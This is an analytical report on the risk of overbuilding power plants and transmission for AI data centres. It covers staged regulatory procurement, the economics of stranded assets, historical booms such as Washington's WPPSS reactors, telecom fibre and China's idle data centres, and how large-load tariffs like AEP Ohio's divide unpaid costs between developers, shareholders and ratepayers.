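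Shao, Yu and Wong (2025), in *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers*, apply a similar method to PJM over 15 years. Their model chooses where and when to build, then tests those choices against many possible days of operation. In the model, PJM could accommodate up to 55 GW of peak data centre demand, with Virginia and northern Illinois as the best locations. Planning data centres and power plants together cuts investment costs by 12.6% and operating costs by 8.25%, compared with planning them separately. These savings are evidence for coordination, which would require developers to accept a planner's choice of sites, but they do not show what a region would save by waiting for signals.

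The earlier cost table gives a rough upper limit on the value of signals in the running example. If the region knew in 2027 which future would occur, it would always choose the cheapest plan. At equal odds, this would save $1.0 billion on average compared with building in stages. With the consultant's 80% chance of a surge, it would save $0.8 billion compared with building everything now, and with the advocate's 30%, about $0.95 billion compared with building in stages. Real signals are late and sometimes wrong, so they are worth less than this. They could still easily justify a small monitoring team, but not several billion dollars of early work.

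### How regulators buy power in stages

Some US states already have parts of such a system. Colorado's Just Transition Solicitation splits a utility's purchase of new power into several rounds. RMI describes a first request for bids, separate transmission filings, a supplemental request, an "incremental need pool" and later resource plans. This lets the regulator approve supply for well-established demand without approving everything in the forecast.

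RMI recommends releasing later rounds only when specified evidence appears, such as signed service agreements, deposits, construction progress or an updated forecast. In the running example, the regulator could approve the line and the first 0.5 GW in 2027, then release the other 1.5 GW once the developer had posted a large deposit and started building. Staging works best with equipment that comes in small units, such as batteries, which a utility can buy 100 MW at a time, rather than nuclear reactors, which it has to buy whole.

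Full planning cycles take years, so a two-year warning can fall entirely between two reviews. Missouri requires utilities to update their resource plans every year between full reviews. The updates show outsiders any changes in the preferred plan, the main uncertainties and what the utility intends to buy. This helps people notice a signal sooner, but an update alone does not oblige the utility to act. The region would need both Missouri's frequent reviews and Colorado's separate approvals.

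### Will anyone stop when the signal appears?

The most serious objection to adaptive plans is that stopping a project is politically difficult, even when an agreed trigger is met. By then, a builder has hired workers, a mayor has promised tax revenue, and lenders expect repayment. People who agreed to the trigger in 2027 may have left, and those who remain can usually find a reason to dismiss the latest quarter's figures as unusual.

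The utility's incentives make this worse. If its shareholders finance half of the $6.3 billion second stage and earn 9.7%, the average return US regulators allowed in 2025, cancelling the stage would cost them about $300 million in profit in the first year alone, so it would be naive to let the utility decide whether an ambiguous signal counts.

As in the earlier example of stopping partway through construction, a region with little left to pay should finish building even if a stop signal appears, although critics may accuse it of ignoring its own trigger. A stop signal therefore has to arrive before the region makes the large payments.

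A flexible plan can itself become hard to change. *Decision making for transformative change* (2023), a review of 44 infrastructure studies, cites a warning that a series of small steps can build up sunk costs and make a major change of direction harder. A region that has paid for a line, a substation and a first plant will find it easier to justify a second plant than it would have in 2027. The review also found that about half of the studies ignored uncertainty about how the system works. If planners misunderstand what drives demand for AI, they may watch the wrong signposts and never reach a trigger. Setting a fixed date to reconsider the whole plan gives some protection against this.

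The Thames plan offers limited reassurance that planners will cut back when the signals change. The Environment Agency acted on its reviews, but every change of date brought work forward, so it never had to cancel a half-built barrier. PJM's special purchase of new capacity is a closer example of restraint. It may shrink by about 90% after utilities lowered their forecasts, but that cut would come before suppliers have signed contracts.

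The region can make its triggers harder to ignore by having a body with no stake in construction measure the signposts and publish the results, and by requiring officials who depart from the plan to explain why. The most effective protection is probably to make stopping the default. Under Colorado's approach, the utility needs a new approval to go further, so if officials argue or do nothing, the second stage remains unbuilt. In a surge, however, the same delay would prolong a shortage. To limit this risk, the regulator could set a deadline for its decision and approve the bridge in advance.

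## Stranded assets and what past cases show

Even a region that builds in stages can finish a power plant just as the demand for it disappears. How much the region loses then depends on the plant's other uses and how long its owner can afford to wait for new demand. Over the past fifty years, builders of nuclear reactors, gas plants, fibre networks and Chinese data centres have all overestimated demand, with very different results.

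### What counts as stranded

A stranded asset loses much of its value before the end of its expected life because demand, technology or rules change. Value here means what the asset can still earn in its best available use, after running costs. If an owner still has to recover $2 billion of a plant's cost and the plant can earn only $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion is stranded.

An idle asset is not stranded if customers will arrive while most of its life is still ahead. Suppose an asset lasts n years, would earn the same amount each year, and stands idle for the first g years. At a cost of capital r, the share of its value that it keeps is

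share kept = [(1 + r)^−g − (1 + r)^−n] / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

At a 7.27% discount rate, a gas plant with a 30-year life keeps 66% of its value if it sits idle for five years, while a chip with a six-year life keeps only 14%. A slump of that length is therefore an expensive delay for the plant's owner, but it makes the chip a stranded asset.

An outdated asset is not stranded while customers still pay well for it. Newer chips do far more computing than Nvidia's H100, but H100 rental prices in China rose by 20–30% between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

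A data centre can also sell at a large loss without being stranded. Suppose a builder borrows to put up a $100 million data centre, goes bankrupt, and sells it for $30 million to a company that fills it with customers at normal prices. The builder and its lenders have lost $70 million, but the data centre is not stranded because it earns as much as expected. It would be stranded if the new owner could fill it only at prices too low to have repaid the $100 million.

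### Washington State's unfinished reactors

In the early 1970s many US utilities expected demand to keep growing fast and committed to building large nuclear plants. Growth slowed after the oil shocks, and the utilities cancelled some of the plants and charged customers for others that were no longer needed, according to RMI. The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities that set out to build five reactors.

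Utilities in the region expected electricity use to grow by 7% a year in the 1970s, which would have nearly doubled it in a decade. It grew by 4% a year, or about 50% over the decade, and by 1983 forecasters expected only 2% a year, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion to $24 billion. This overspending helped cause the shortfall in demand, because utilities passed the cost on to customers. The retail price of electricity nearly doubled between 1979 and 1983, so customers used less than planners had expected.

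Plants 4 and 5 did worst. The Supply System paid for them entirely by selling bonds, and sold more bonds to pay the interest on the earlier ones. By March 1981 it had sold $2.25 billion in bonds, its original estimate for completing both plants, but one plant was 16% complete and the other 11%. Two months later the estimate was almost $12 billion. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation* (1988) adds that each demand forecast was lower than the one before, and actual use was lower still. Managers also knew more than investors did. In November 1980 their staff estimated that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, but the Supply System announced an increase of only $1.4 billion.

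It cancelled both plants in January 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay even if the plants were never finished, but the state's supreme court ruled in June 1983 that Washington's public utilities had no authority to make such a promise. The utilities refused to pay the next interest instalment, which led to what was then the largest municipal bond default in US history, according to Financial History (2022). Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar (The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*). Many were ordinary savers, because funds sold mainly to individuals held about a quarter of the bonds. Rating agencies had given the bonds A grades throughout their four years of sale.

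The ruling spared the utilities' customers a large bill. One small cooperative's share of the debt would have raised its members' rates by 60%, according to OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*. Customers still had to pay for plants 1, 2 and 3, because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power in the region, had agreed to cover their debts out of its revenue. It kept paying for all three, although only plant 2 ever opened. Plant 1 was about two-thirds complete when work stopped.

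### The gas plants built around 2000

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that officials believed such claims and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, at great cost to investors. Data centres used only 4–5% of US electricity in 2025.

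The forecast about computers was only part of the cause. Several states had recently opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants, which could then be completed in two or three years. Many of the plants opened when there was already more generating capacity than the market needed and gas was becoming more expensive. NRG Energy and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003 and Calpine in 2005, so shareholders and lenders bore much of the loss.

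Most of the plants survived their owners' bankruptcies. When shale drilling made gas cheap towards the end of the decade, they ran far more and took business from coal plants. Lovins is right that the country didn't need them when they opened, but it used them heavily later. Their owners had not planned for this, and a plant burning a fuel that stayed expensive might never have recovered.

### Fibre that went dark

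Telecom companies made a similar mistake in the same years. Their US capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but a popular claim at the time was that it doubled every 100 days, which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Better equipment also let each strand of fibre carry much more data, so the companies needed fewer strands than they had laid. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed.

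Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* cites some estimates that 85–95% of the fibre was unused after the crash. That figure exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench, and extra strands add little. Marciniak also cites research by Hogendorn, who found less overbuilding after separating the routes that companies physically owned from those they had swapped or leased to each other.

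Traffic kept growing after the crash and gradually filled much of the network. Companies such as Google and Netflix then grew quickly by using cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for. Many of those investors had already lost their money and did not benefit from the recovery.

### China's empty data centres

China launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to move computing to its western provinces, where power is cheap. Its economic planning agency put the total cost at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). After ChatGPT appeared, local governments, state-backed companies and speculators began announcing AI data centres. By 2024 they had announced more than 500 and finished at least 150, but Chinese media reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. These figures come from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which AIwire summarised in *China’s Race to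 Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

The builders had expected to rent chips to companies that were training their own models. More than 140 companies registered to build large models in 2024, but only about 10% were still active at the end of the year. DeepSeek's R1 model can explain only part of the slump in demand, although many accounts blame it. R1 was cheap and freely available, which gave smaller companies a reason to stop training their own models, but it appeared in January 2025, after most of them had already dropped out.

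Demand was also moving to inference (running finished models for users), and many of the new centres were too far from users to give the quick answers they wanted. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* adds that remote regions lacked fast fibre connections and skilled workers. The monthly rent for an H100 server fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Some centres ran at 20–30% of capacity, and more than 100 projects collapsed (Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters). The national government began a review of the industry and planned a state-run network to sell the surplus (Malay Mail, 2025). The government also restricted new large centres in cities where existing ones were less than half used.

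Within a year the problem had reversed, and the best chips were in short supply. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes a severe shortage in April 2026. Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package, and the AI company Zhipu had cut sales of its coding plan to a fifth of their earlier level. One reason for the shortage was the spread of AI agents, which can process tens or hundreds of times as much text per task as a chatbot.

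*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that, despite the shortage, some less advanced capacity was still underused in July because of incompatible software and poor coordination. In November, Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, told a conference that surplus and shortage exist at the same time. Customers may need a different type of chip, need it at a different hour, or be too far from the cheap power (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

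China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *中, 컴퓨팅 파워 '규모 경쟁' 넘어 '가치 경쟁'으로* (2026), an increase that makes the earlier glut look small. It is unclear how many of the 150 centres are now full. Those with good chips and connections were probably idle only temporarily, but some of the others may be stranded.

### What decided the outcome

| Case | Remaining life | Other uses | Debt | Construction |
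|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington plants 4 and 5 | none, because they were unfinished | none | the entire cost, including interest | 11–16% complete after four to five years |
| Gas plants | decades | any customer on the grid | heavy | two to three years |
| Fibre | decades | any kind of data | heavy | a few years |
| Chinese data centres | decades for buildings, a few years for chips | inference, if chips and location suit it | varied, often with state backing | within about two years |

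Whether an asset became useful again depended most on how long it lasted and whether it could serve different customers. Debt mainly determined who owned it by then. WorldCom's lenders could take over a working network, but an unfinished reactor needs new money every month, so the Supply System abandoned its plants when it could no longer borrow.

Speed of construction had mixed effects. In Washington, construction was slow enough that forecasts had years to go wrong while interest accumulated. Dozens of gas and data centre companies could build quickly, so they responded to the same high prices before any of them could see how much the others were building. A fast builder can at least stop sooner, provided it tracks its competitors' projects as well as demand.

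These four cases are useful for comparing the parts of an AI campus. We cannot use them to estimate how often booms end badly, because they are well known for ending badly. The table applies the formula to five idle years at 7.27%, using the asset lives given earlier, with 40 years for substations and lines.

| Layer | Value kept after five idle years | Uses if the campus never needs it |
|---|---|---|
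| Chips and servers | 14% | other AI work, if compute is still scarce |
| Shell, cooling, wiring | 24–69% | other data centre tenants, but little else |
| Substation and transformers | 69% | nearby factories or housing; transformers can be moved |
| Gas plant | 66% | any customer the grid can reach; none if it has no grid connection |
| Nuclear plant | about 70% | the same as for gas, but none if unfinished |
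| Transmission line | 69% | depends on who else is along the route |

Chips have the shortest useful life of these assets, but their owner buys them in batches and can skip the next one. Much of their financing is debt, so a slump could force a sale when rental prices are lowest. A nuclear plant has the highest risk of being stranded before it opens, because it is slow to build and has no value until it is finished, but the lowest risk once it is running. For a region, the safest investment is a power line or substation where other customers already want to connect.

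Resale offers less protection than it seems to. The queue for new gas turbines is five years long, so an owner who no longer needs a turbine could probably sell it easily today. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, many owners would try to sell at once and the queue would shrink.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unused fibre was still useful years later, when traffic caught up, but AI chips do not stay useful that long. If AI had a slump like the telecom one, later companies would inherit buildings, cooling systems and grid connections rather than useful chips. Marciniak notes that even a building or a power contract may lose value if it is in the wrong place. Because chips account for most of a campus's cost, an AI glut would leave much less usable infrastructure per dollar spent than the fibre glut did.

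Compute was also scarce in 2026, whereas fibre was plentiful by 2001. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that half the providers surveyed had sold out of H100 and similar chips, and that customers had already booked all new capacity due before August or September. This is strong evidence against a glut in 2026 but weaker evidence about 2031, when the region's first plants would open. A shortage also encourages everyone to order more at the same time, which can lead to a later glut.

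Marciniak also points out that profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom, while indebted newcomers paid for much of the fibre. This difference has narrowed because the profitable companies now have much less spare cash.

Demand could also fall short because AI succeeds. In the earlier booms, demand grew more slowly than builders had hoped. Very capable AI might design chips and algorithms so efficient that existing sites could do all the work. Lovins estimates that efficiency already quadruples roughly every year. But according to figures cited by Caixin, weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose seven- to eightfold in a year. If these figures are typical, use is outpacing efficiency. China's experience fits this so far, since cheaper models were followed by a shortage rather than a lasting glut, but one country over two years is not much evidence.

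Governments could also restrict very capable AI because they consider it dangerous. A cap on large training runs would leave sites that can only do training idle, even if demand for the resulting models stayed high. If the cap lasted five years, a gas plant would keep most of its value, but the chips would lose nearly all of theirs. None of the four cases involved a sudden legal limit on a product that customers still wanted. Site owners can reduce this risk by making sure their buildings suit inference as well as training.

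### Would other customers use the surplus power?

*Powering AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, argues that the risk of building too much power is small because factories, homes and shops can all use electricity from a plant built for data centres, whereas fibre could serve only one purpose. It also expects 50–75 GW of ageing coal and gas plants to close by 2030, and new plants could replace them. McKinsey wrote the article for power companies, which earn money by building, while Lovins, who warns about overbuilding, co-founded the clean-energy campaign group RMI.

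McKinsey's national figures support its view fairly well. The United States has about 40 GW of spare capacity and 100 GW of firmly planned additions. After closures, 65–90 GW is left to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a shortage of 30–55 GW. If only half of the new demand appeared, the surplus would be 5–30 GW, which is modest for a national grid. Owners could increase the surplus by keeping old plants open, as some already do because they expect demand from data centres.

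The contrast with fibre is less convincing. Fibre had one purpose and still found customers, because traffic kept growing while the fibre lasted. Electricity has more uses, but a power plant can serve only the customers that lines connect to it, and McKinsey says new high-voltage lines can take more than a decade in parts of the country. Many developers also plan permanent power plants on their own sites, which other customers could use only through a grid connection.

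The region can estimate how long its surplus would last. Suppose its other customers have a peak demand of 10 GW, and the campus uses only 0.5 GW of the 2 GW built for it. If the other demand grows by 2% a year, it takes about seven years to absorb the remaining 1.5 GW, and the region pays roughly $2 billion for unused capacity in that time. At 1% growth, it takes fourteen years and costs about $4 billion. If a 1 GW coal plant nearby closes just as the new plants open, and growth is 2%, the surplus is gone in two and a half years and costs only about $0.25 billion. A planned closure nearby is therefore a good reason to worry less about overbuilding.

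Finding a use for surplus power is also easier than recovering its cost. In RMI's Midwestern model, overbuilding costs $0.7–1.1 billion a year even though the model includes other growth in demand and the replacement of old coal plants. Other customers use some of the new plants, but a utility planning for them alone would have chosen a smaller and cheaper set.

Western China built more wind and solar power than local customers and the grid could take. Demand did not absorb the surplus, even though China's electricity use was growing quickly. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the government's latest energy plan treats computing as a way to use up the excess.

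McKinsey considers demand relatively certain until 2030, but its scenarios diverge after that, when the region's gas turbines would arrive.

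## Who pays if the demand does not come

Other customers may eventually use the surplus plants and lines, but until then somebody has to cover their cost. In the United States, who pays depends on how regulators set a utility's prices and on what the data centre's owner has promised.

### Why a utility may gain from building too much

Most utilities are local monopolies, so a public commission decides how much each may collect from its customers. The usual formula is

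revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

The rate base is the money a utility has invested and not yet recovered. The utility passes on its fuel and wages roughly at cost, so its profit comes mainly from the return on this investment.

*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), by Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, describes a consequence of this. If the allowed return is higher than investors require, every extra dollar they invest earns them a surplus. The utility then has a reason to build more than it needs, and to prefer a new line to a cheaper remedy such as paying customers to use less at peak times. Suppose shareholders finance half of the region's $8 billion investment, the regulator allows them a 9.7% return, and they would have accepted 8%. Their surplus in the first year is $68 million, even if the campus stands empty, as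 long as the regulator leaves the investment in the rate base.

If the allowed return is too low, a utility would rather build too little than too much. Regulators can also refuse to let a utility recover money it spent unwisely or on plants nobody uses. In 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that kept the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of customers' bills. Economists who tested the overbuilding theory in the 1970s got mixed results.

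Data centres give utilities an unusually large opportunity to invest. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves parts of eleven states, has raised its five-year investment plan by 30% to $100 billion (Howland, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, 2026). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026), whose members pay AEP's bills, argues that utilities gain from high forecasts while customers carry the risk. In July 2026, AEP's Ohio subsidiary cut its forecasts for several classes of commercial and industrial customers by up to 33%, after the association challenged them and the regulator's staff agreed that several were much too high (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge*, 2026). This is some evidence for the association's argument, although the forecasts could also have been too high because of an honest mistake.

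### Where an unused dollar goes

If a utility builds a power line for a data centre that never uses it, the data centre's owner pays first, but only as much as its contract requires. If the owner cannot pay, the utility can draw on collateral, which is cash or a guarantee that the owner provided in advance. The utility may also find another customer for the line.

The regulator decides who pays the rest. If it leaves the line in the rate base, households and businesses pay through higher bills. If it removes the line, shareholders take the loss. Lenders lose money only if the loss is too large for shareholders to absorb. According to an analyst quoted by S&P Global, this happened after the rush into unregulated power plants around 2000, when many companies handed plants to their creditors.

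A cooperative's customers own it, so there are no outside shareholders to share the loss. Utility Dive reports that the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centres to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032. If the data centres left, the remaining customers could not plausibly pay for equipment built to serve users that bought about twenty times as much energy as they do.

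### What AEP Ohio asks of a data centre

Large-load tariffs are meant to make the data centre's owner pay more of that dollar. AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023. It later reported enquiries from over 50 customers for more than 30,000 MW at more than 90 sites (Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*). Data centres in the area drew about 600 MW at the time. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered the utility to introduce a tariff and start connecting data centres again.

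The Ohio tariff applies to new data centre loads above 25 MW. The law firm Vorys sets out most of its terms in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

| Term | AEP Ohio's rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum payment | up to 85% of contracted capacity, even if the customer uses less |
| Staged ramp | up to four years to reach full size |
| Contract length | at least eight years after the ramp |
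| Collateral | required unless the customer has high credit ratings and cash worth over ten times the collateral |
| Exit fee | three years of minimum charges, available only from five years after the ramp |
| Cancellation before opening | all construction costs, also due if the customer delays by more than 12 months |

Customers on the shortest contract save nothing by leaving early. Five years after the ramp, they have three years left, so the exit fee equals what they would have owed anyway. A customer can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of the customer's capacity to another customer, which would reduce its bill. According to Power Magazine, AEP Ohio must record money from exit fees and seized collateral as a debt to its customers, which prevents the utility from recovering the same costs twice.

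### How much of a line do twelve years of payments cover?

Suppose a line costs $1 billion and lasts 40 years. At a 7.27% cost of capital, the utility needs $77 million a year to recover the cost in equal instalments. A customer who paid all of this for twelve years would still leave $915 million unpaid.

Minimum payments are lower than that. In the first four years, AEP Ohio bases them on 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the contracted load, as Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports. Assume that the customer pays 85% of the charge for those shares, and 85% of the full charge for the next eight years. The twelve yearly shares, each discounted to the start, add up to 6.82, so the payments cover

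0.85 × 6.82 × $77 million ≈ $450 million

or 45% of the line. Utilities usually depreciate assets by the same amount each year, which makes the charges higher at first and raises the share to about 51%. In practice, customers pay an average price for the whole network instead of the cost of one line, so this is only a rough guide.

The next table shows what happens if the customer fails. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the collateral as 50% of minimum charges, which is interpreted here as half of the total over the contract. The calculation uses equal instalments and values every payment as of the start of the contract.

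| What the data centre's owner does | Owner pays, per dollar | Left for others |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the minimum for 12 years, then leaves | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| Fails after 4 years, having provided collateral | 42 cents | 58 cents |
| Fails after 4 years without collateral | 16 cents | 84 cents |

Collateral is therefore nearly as good as a customer who keeps paying, which is why the exemption for highly rated companies matters. These companies seldom fail within four years, but a good rating is less reassuring over twelve, and Washington's nuclear bonds had A grades the whole time they were being sold.

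On the same terms, the developer in the running example would cover a little under half of the region's $8 billion, leaving others to pay more than $4 billion if no new customers appeared. To recover the full $8 billion from the minimum payments, the region would have to set the full charge at about $1.4 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of the yearly cost of a 2 GW campus, based on Epoch AI's central estimate. Developers may dislike such terms, but a company confident in its own forecast could afford them.

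### What the tariff revealed in Ohio and Indiana

Tariffs also show how serious developers are. AEP Ohio first asked developers in its queue to pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for an engineering study, and they paid for studies covering 13,023 MW at 36 sites. It then presented contracts, and by February 2026 developers had signed for only 5,642 MW.

The manufacturers' association replies that AEP never used the 30,000 MW figure for planning, so the drop from that figure proves little (Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). This is a fair objection to AEP's publicity, but it doesn't explain why developers who had named a site and paid for a study then declined to sign for more than half of the capacity.

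RMI reports that forecasts for 2030 fell by about a third for AEP Ohio and a half for its sister company, Indiana Michigan Power. These falls match the changes between AEP's *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024) and *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025). Both documents cover only demand added by large customers, so the forecasts of total demand fell by less.

| Added demand, in MW | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast |
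|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, by 2029 | 4,443 | 6,338 |
| AEP Ohio, by 2030 | 11,421 | 7,615 |
| AEP Ohio, eventually | not given | 22,272 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, by 2029 | 3,265 | 2,526 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, by 2030 | 6,045 | 3,192 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, eventually | not given | 3,458 |

In Ohio, much of the fall in the 2030 forecast is a delay. The 2024 forecast included 6,700 MW of unsigned requests, while the 2025 forecast has the new tariff's customers arriving from 2031 to 2035. The forecast for 2029 rose by 43%. In Indiana, the forecast fell for every year up to 2030, and AEP expects little growth afterwards, so the halving there looks more like demand that disappeared. But AEP also became stricter about which unsigned requests to count, which would have lowered both states' 2030 forecasts even without new tariffs.

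The Ohio tariff may have raised AEP's forecast in another way. In 2024 AEP counted 60% of the load that unsigned customers with land had requested. In 2025 it counted 85% of the 13 GW in its studies, or 11.1 GW, because customers would have to pay for that share. The manufacturers' association says this inflated the forecast by at least 3.3 GW, according to Utility Dive. The criticism seems right, because a minimum payment doesn't determine how much power a campus will draw. Customers also later signed for only about half of the 11.1 GW.

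The tariff covers less of AEP Ohio's business than its publicity suggests. Developers had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before it took effect, so less than a third of the 17,861 MW under contract in February was signed under it. Risk is also becoming more concentrated. By October, AEP's contracted load across all its states had risen 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW campus in Ohio. For comparison, peak demand from all of AEP Ohio's customers has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years.

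The rules may also change, because opponents have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. In March 2026, the state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

### When the utility also owns the power plants

AEP Ohio's tariff mainly covers the cost of power lines, because Ohio customers can choose who supplies their electricity. Households can therefore still pay more when data centres push up the price of power. Meeting the new demand adds as much as $9 billion a year to electricity bills in PJM's 13 states, according to *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026). Expected demand creates this cost even if the demand never comes.

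A data centre in Ohio that loses its electricity supplier can return to the utility's default service, which might raise prices for everyone else on it. To protect those customers, Ohio's regulator ordered in August 2026 that the data centre must give 180 days' notice, and that AEP Ohio must buy its power separately and charge it the full cost (PUCO, 2026).

In Georgia and Louisiana, utilities own power plants as well as lines, so the unpaid costs can be larger if an expected customer does not come. Georgia's regulator approved almost 10,000 MW of new capacity for Georgia Power, nearly 6,000 MW of it gas, as part of a plan that forecasts 15,600 MW of demand from 32 large customers. A rule from January 2025 makes customers above 100 MW responsible for the generation and lines needed to serve them. It also extends the maximum contract from 5 to 15 years and allows Georgia Power to set minimum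 bills. A customer paying its full share for 15 years would cover about 74% of the cost of a 30-year gas plant. The rule's weakness is that it leaves much of the detail to the utility's contracts.

Entergy's plan for Meta in Louisiana has grown from three gas units to more than 5,200 MW of additional gas plants, along with up to 2,500 MW of solar power. Meta's promise to cover the revenue requirement of the first three units is better protection than an 85% minimum because it is tied to the plants' actual cost, including any overruns. But the promise lasts only as long as the contract. If Meta leaves before Entergy has recovered its investment, regulators will still have to decide whether customers or shareholders pay the rest.

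### Other rules in 2026

About three dozen US utilities had adopted tariffs for large customers by the end of 2025. In Virginia, Dominion's 14-year contracts will require large customers to pay for at least 85% of the line capacity and 60% of the generation they contract for. Assuming no ramp-up period, these payments would cover 57% of the cost of a 40-year line and 43% of the cost of a 30-year gas plant. Dominion's other customers are therefore less protected from the cost of unused power plants than from the cost of unused lines.

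Outsiders cannot judge some terms. Alabama Power has proposed a tariff without stating contract lengths or minimum bills, and it redacted the key terms of the contracts it filed. According to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), its contracts would take effect after 45 days unless the regulator objected.

Federal bodies have been more concerned with blackouts. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, told utilities and grid operators to take seven actions on the risks from computing loads, including better monitoring and testing. It also created a registration class for many computing sites of 20 MW or more (Nixon Peabody, 2026). These rules may prevent data centres from disrupting the grid, but they do not cover who pays if a data centre stands empty.

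Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. New ones must provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power they request, and add renewable supply, as Marciniak describes. Under such a rule, a developer requesting 2 GW would have to finance 2 GW of plants or batteries, so its own investors would lose the most if demand disappeared. The public could still have to pay for the power lines. The rule is also expensive for developers, which may build in another country instead.

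### Campuses that leave the grid

A developer can avoid utility tariffs by never connecting to the grid. Amazon is reportedly developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered campus in West Texas, and Microsoft and Chevron are working on one of about 2 GW nearby. Pomerantz, a critic of utilities, attributes this trend toward off-grid power mainly to speed, because a grid connection can take five to seven years. Many of these projects are speculative and will never be built.

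An off-grid campus has an advantage for ratepayers, since no utility has built anything for it. If Amazon's demand fell short, Amazon and its partners would lose the money. But the power plants would be harder to reuse than plants on the grid, and other regions would have waited longer for turbines because of them. BNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that off-grid gas projects for data centres would raise emissions from US power generation by 20–33% if developers built them all.

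The grid's other customers also lose a possible contributor to their fixed costs. If the campus in the running example paid the region $900 million a year and cost $800 million a year to serve, other customers' bills could fall by a total of $100 million a year. Utilities increasingly make this argument, according to Utility Dive, but the saving depends on the price of new supply. Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying their full cost of service, yet estimated that future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill, because new plants and lines are expensive and all customers share some of the cost.

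### Projects at risk after the November elections

Voters can also stop a campus that has a willing developer and enough power. Data centres became a campaign issue in both parties in 2026. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, moved to restrict data centres in rural areas (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026).

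*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the election results put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Developers would never have built many of those projects anyway, so the lost demand would be less than 191 GW. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects developers to complete only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030. About 19 GW of that 121 GW (16%) still needs approval. If the new Texas governor pauses permits until September 2027, as she has promised, Rystad expects this to delay about 3 GW.

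Projects due soon are the safest. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen found in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026) that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction. Builders had not started most of the 62 GW expected nationally in 2028. The region's campus is due in 2031, so it would have to keep political support through several more elections.

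Rystad adds that most of the winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, so stricter tariffs may affect more projects than bans do. A region's contract should still specify who pays if a new government delays the campus. Under AEP Ohio's cancellation rule, the customer pays for long delays, but a developer will probably seek an exception for delays it did not cause.

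### Do good tariffs solve the problem?

Strict large-load tariffs discourage speculative requests and make developers pay for much of what they request. If the region builds less as a result, it avoids some waste. But once it has built a line that nobody uses, the tariff can only determine who bears the loss.

A long contract protects a utility only if the customer stays solvent. In a US bankruptcy, the customer can abandon the contract, and the utility has to compete with other creditors for what it is owed. CoreWeave, for example, gets over 70% of its revenue from Microsoft and Nvidia, so its ability to pay depends heavily on them. A utility can reduce this risk by demanding a guarantee from a wealthy parent company, or collateral that grows when the customer's credit rating falls. The extra collateral may come too late, because a company in trouble will struggle to find more cash.

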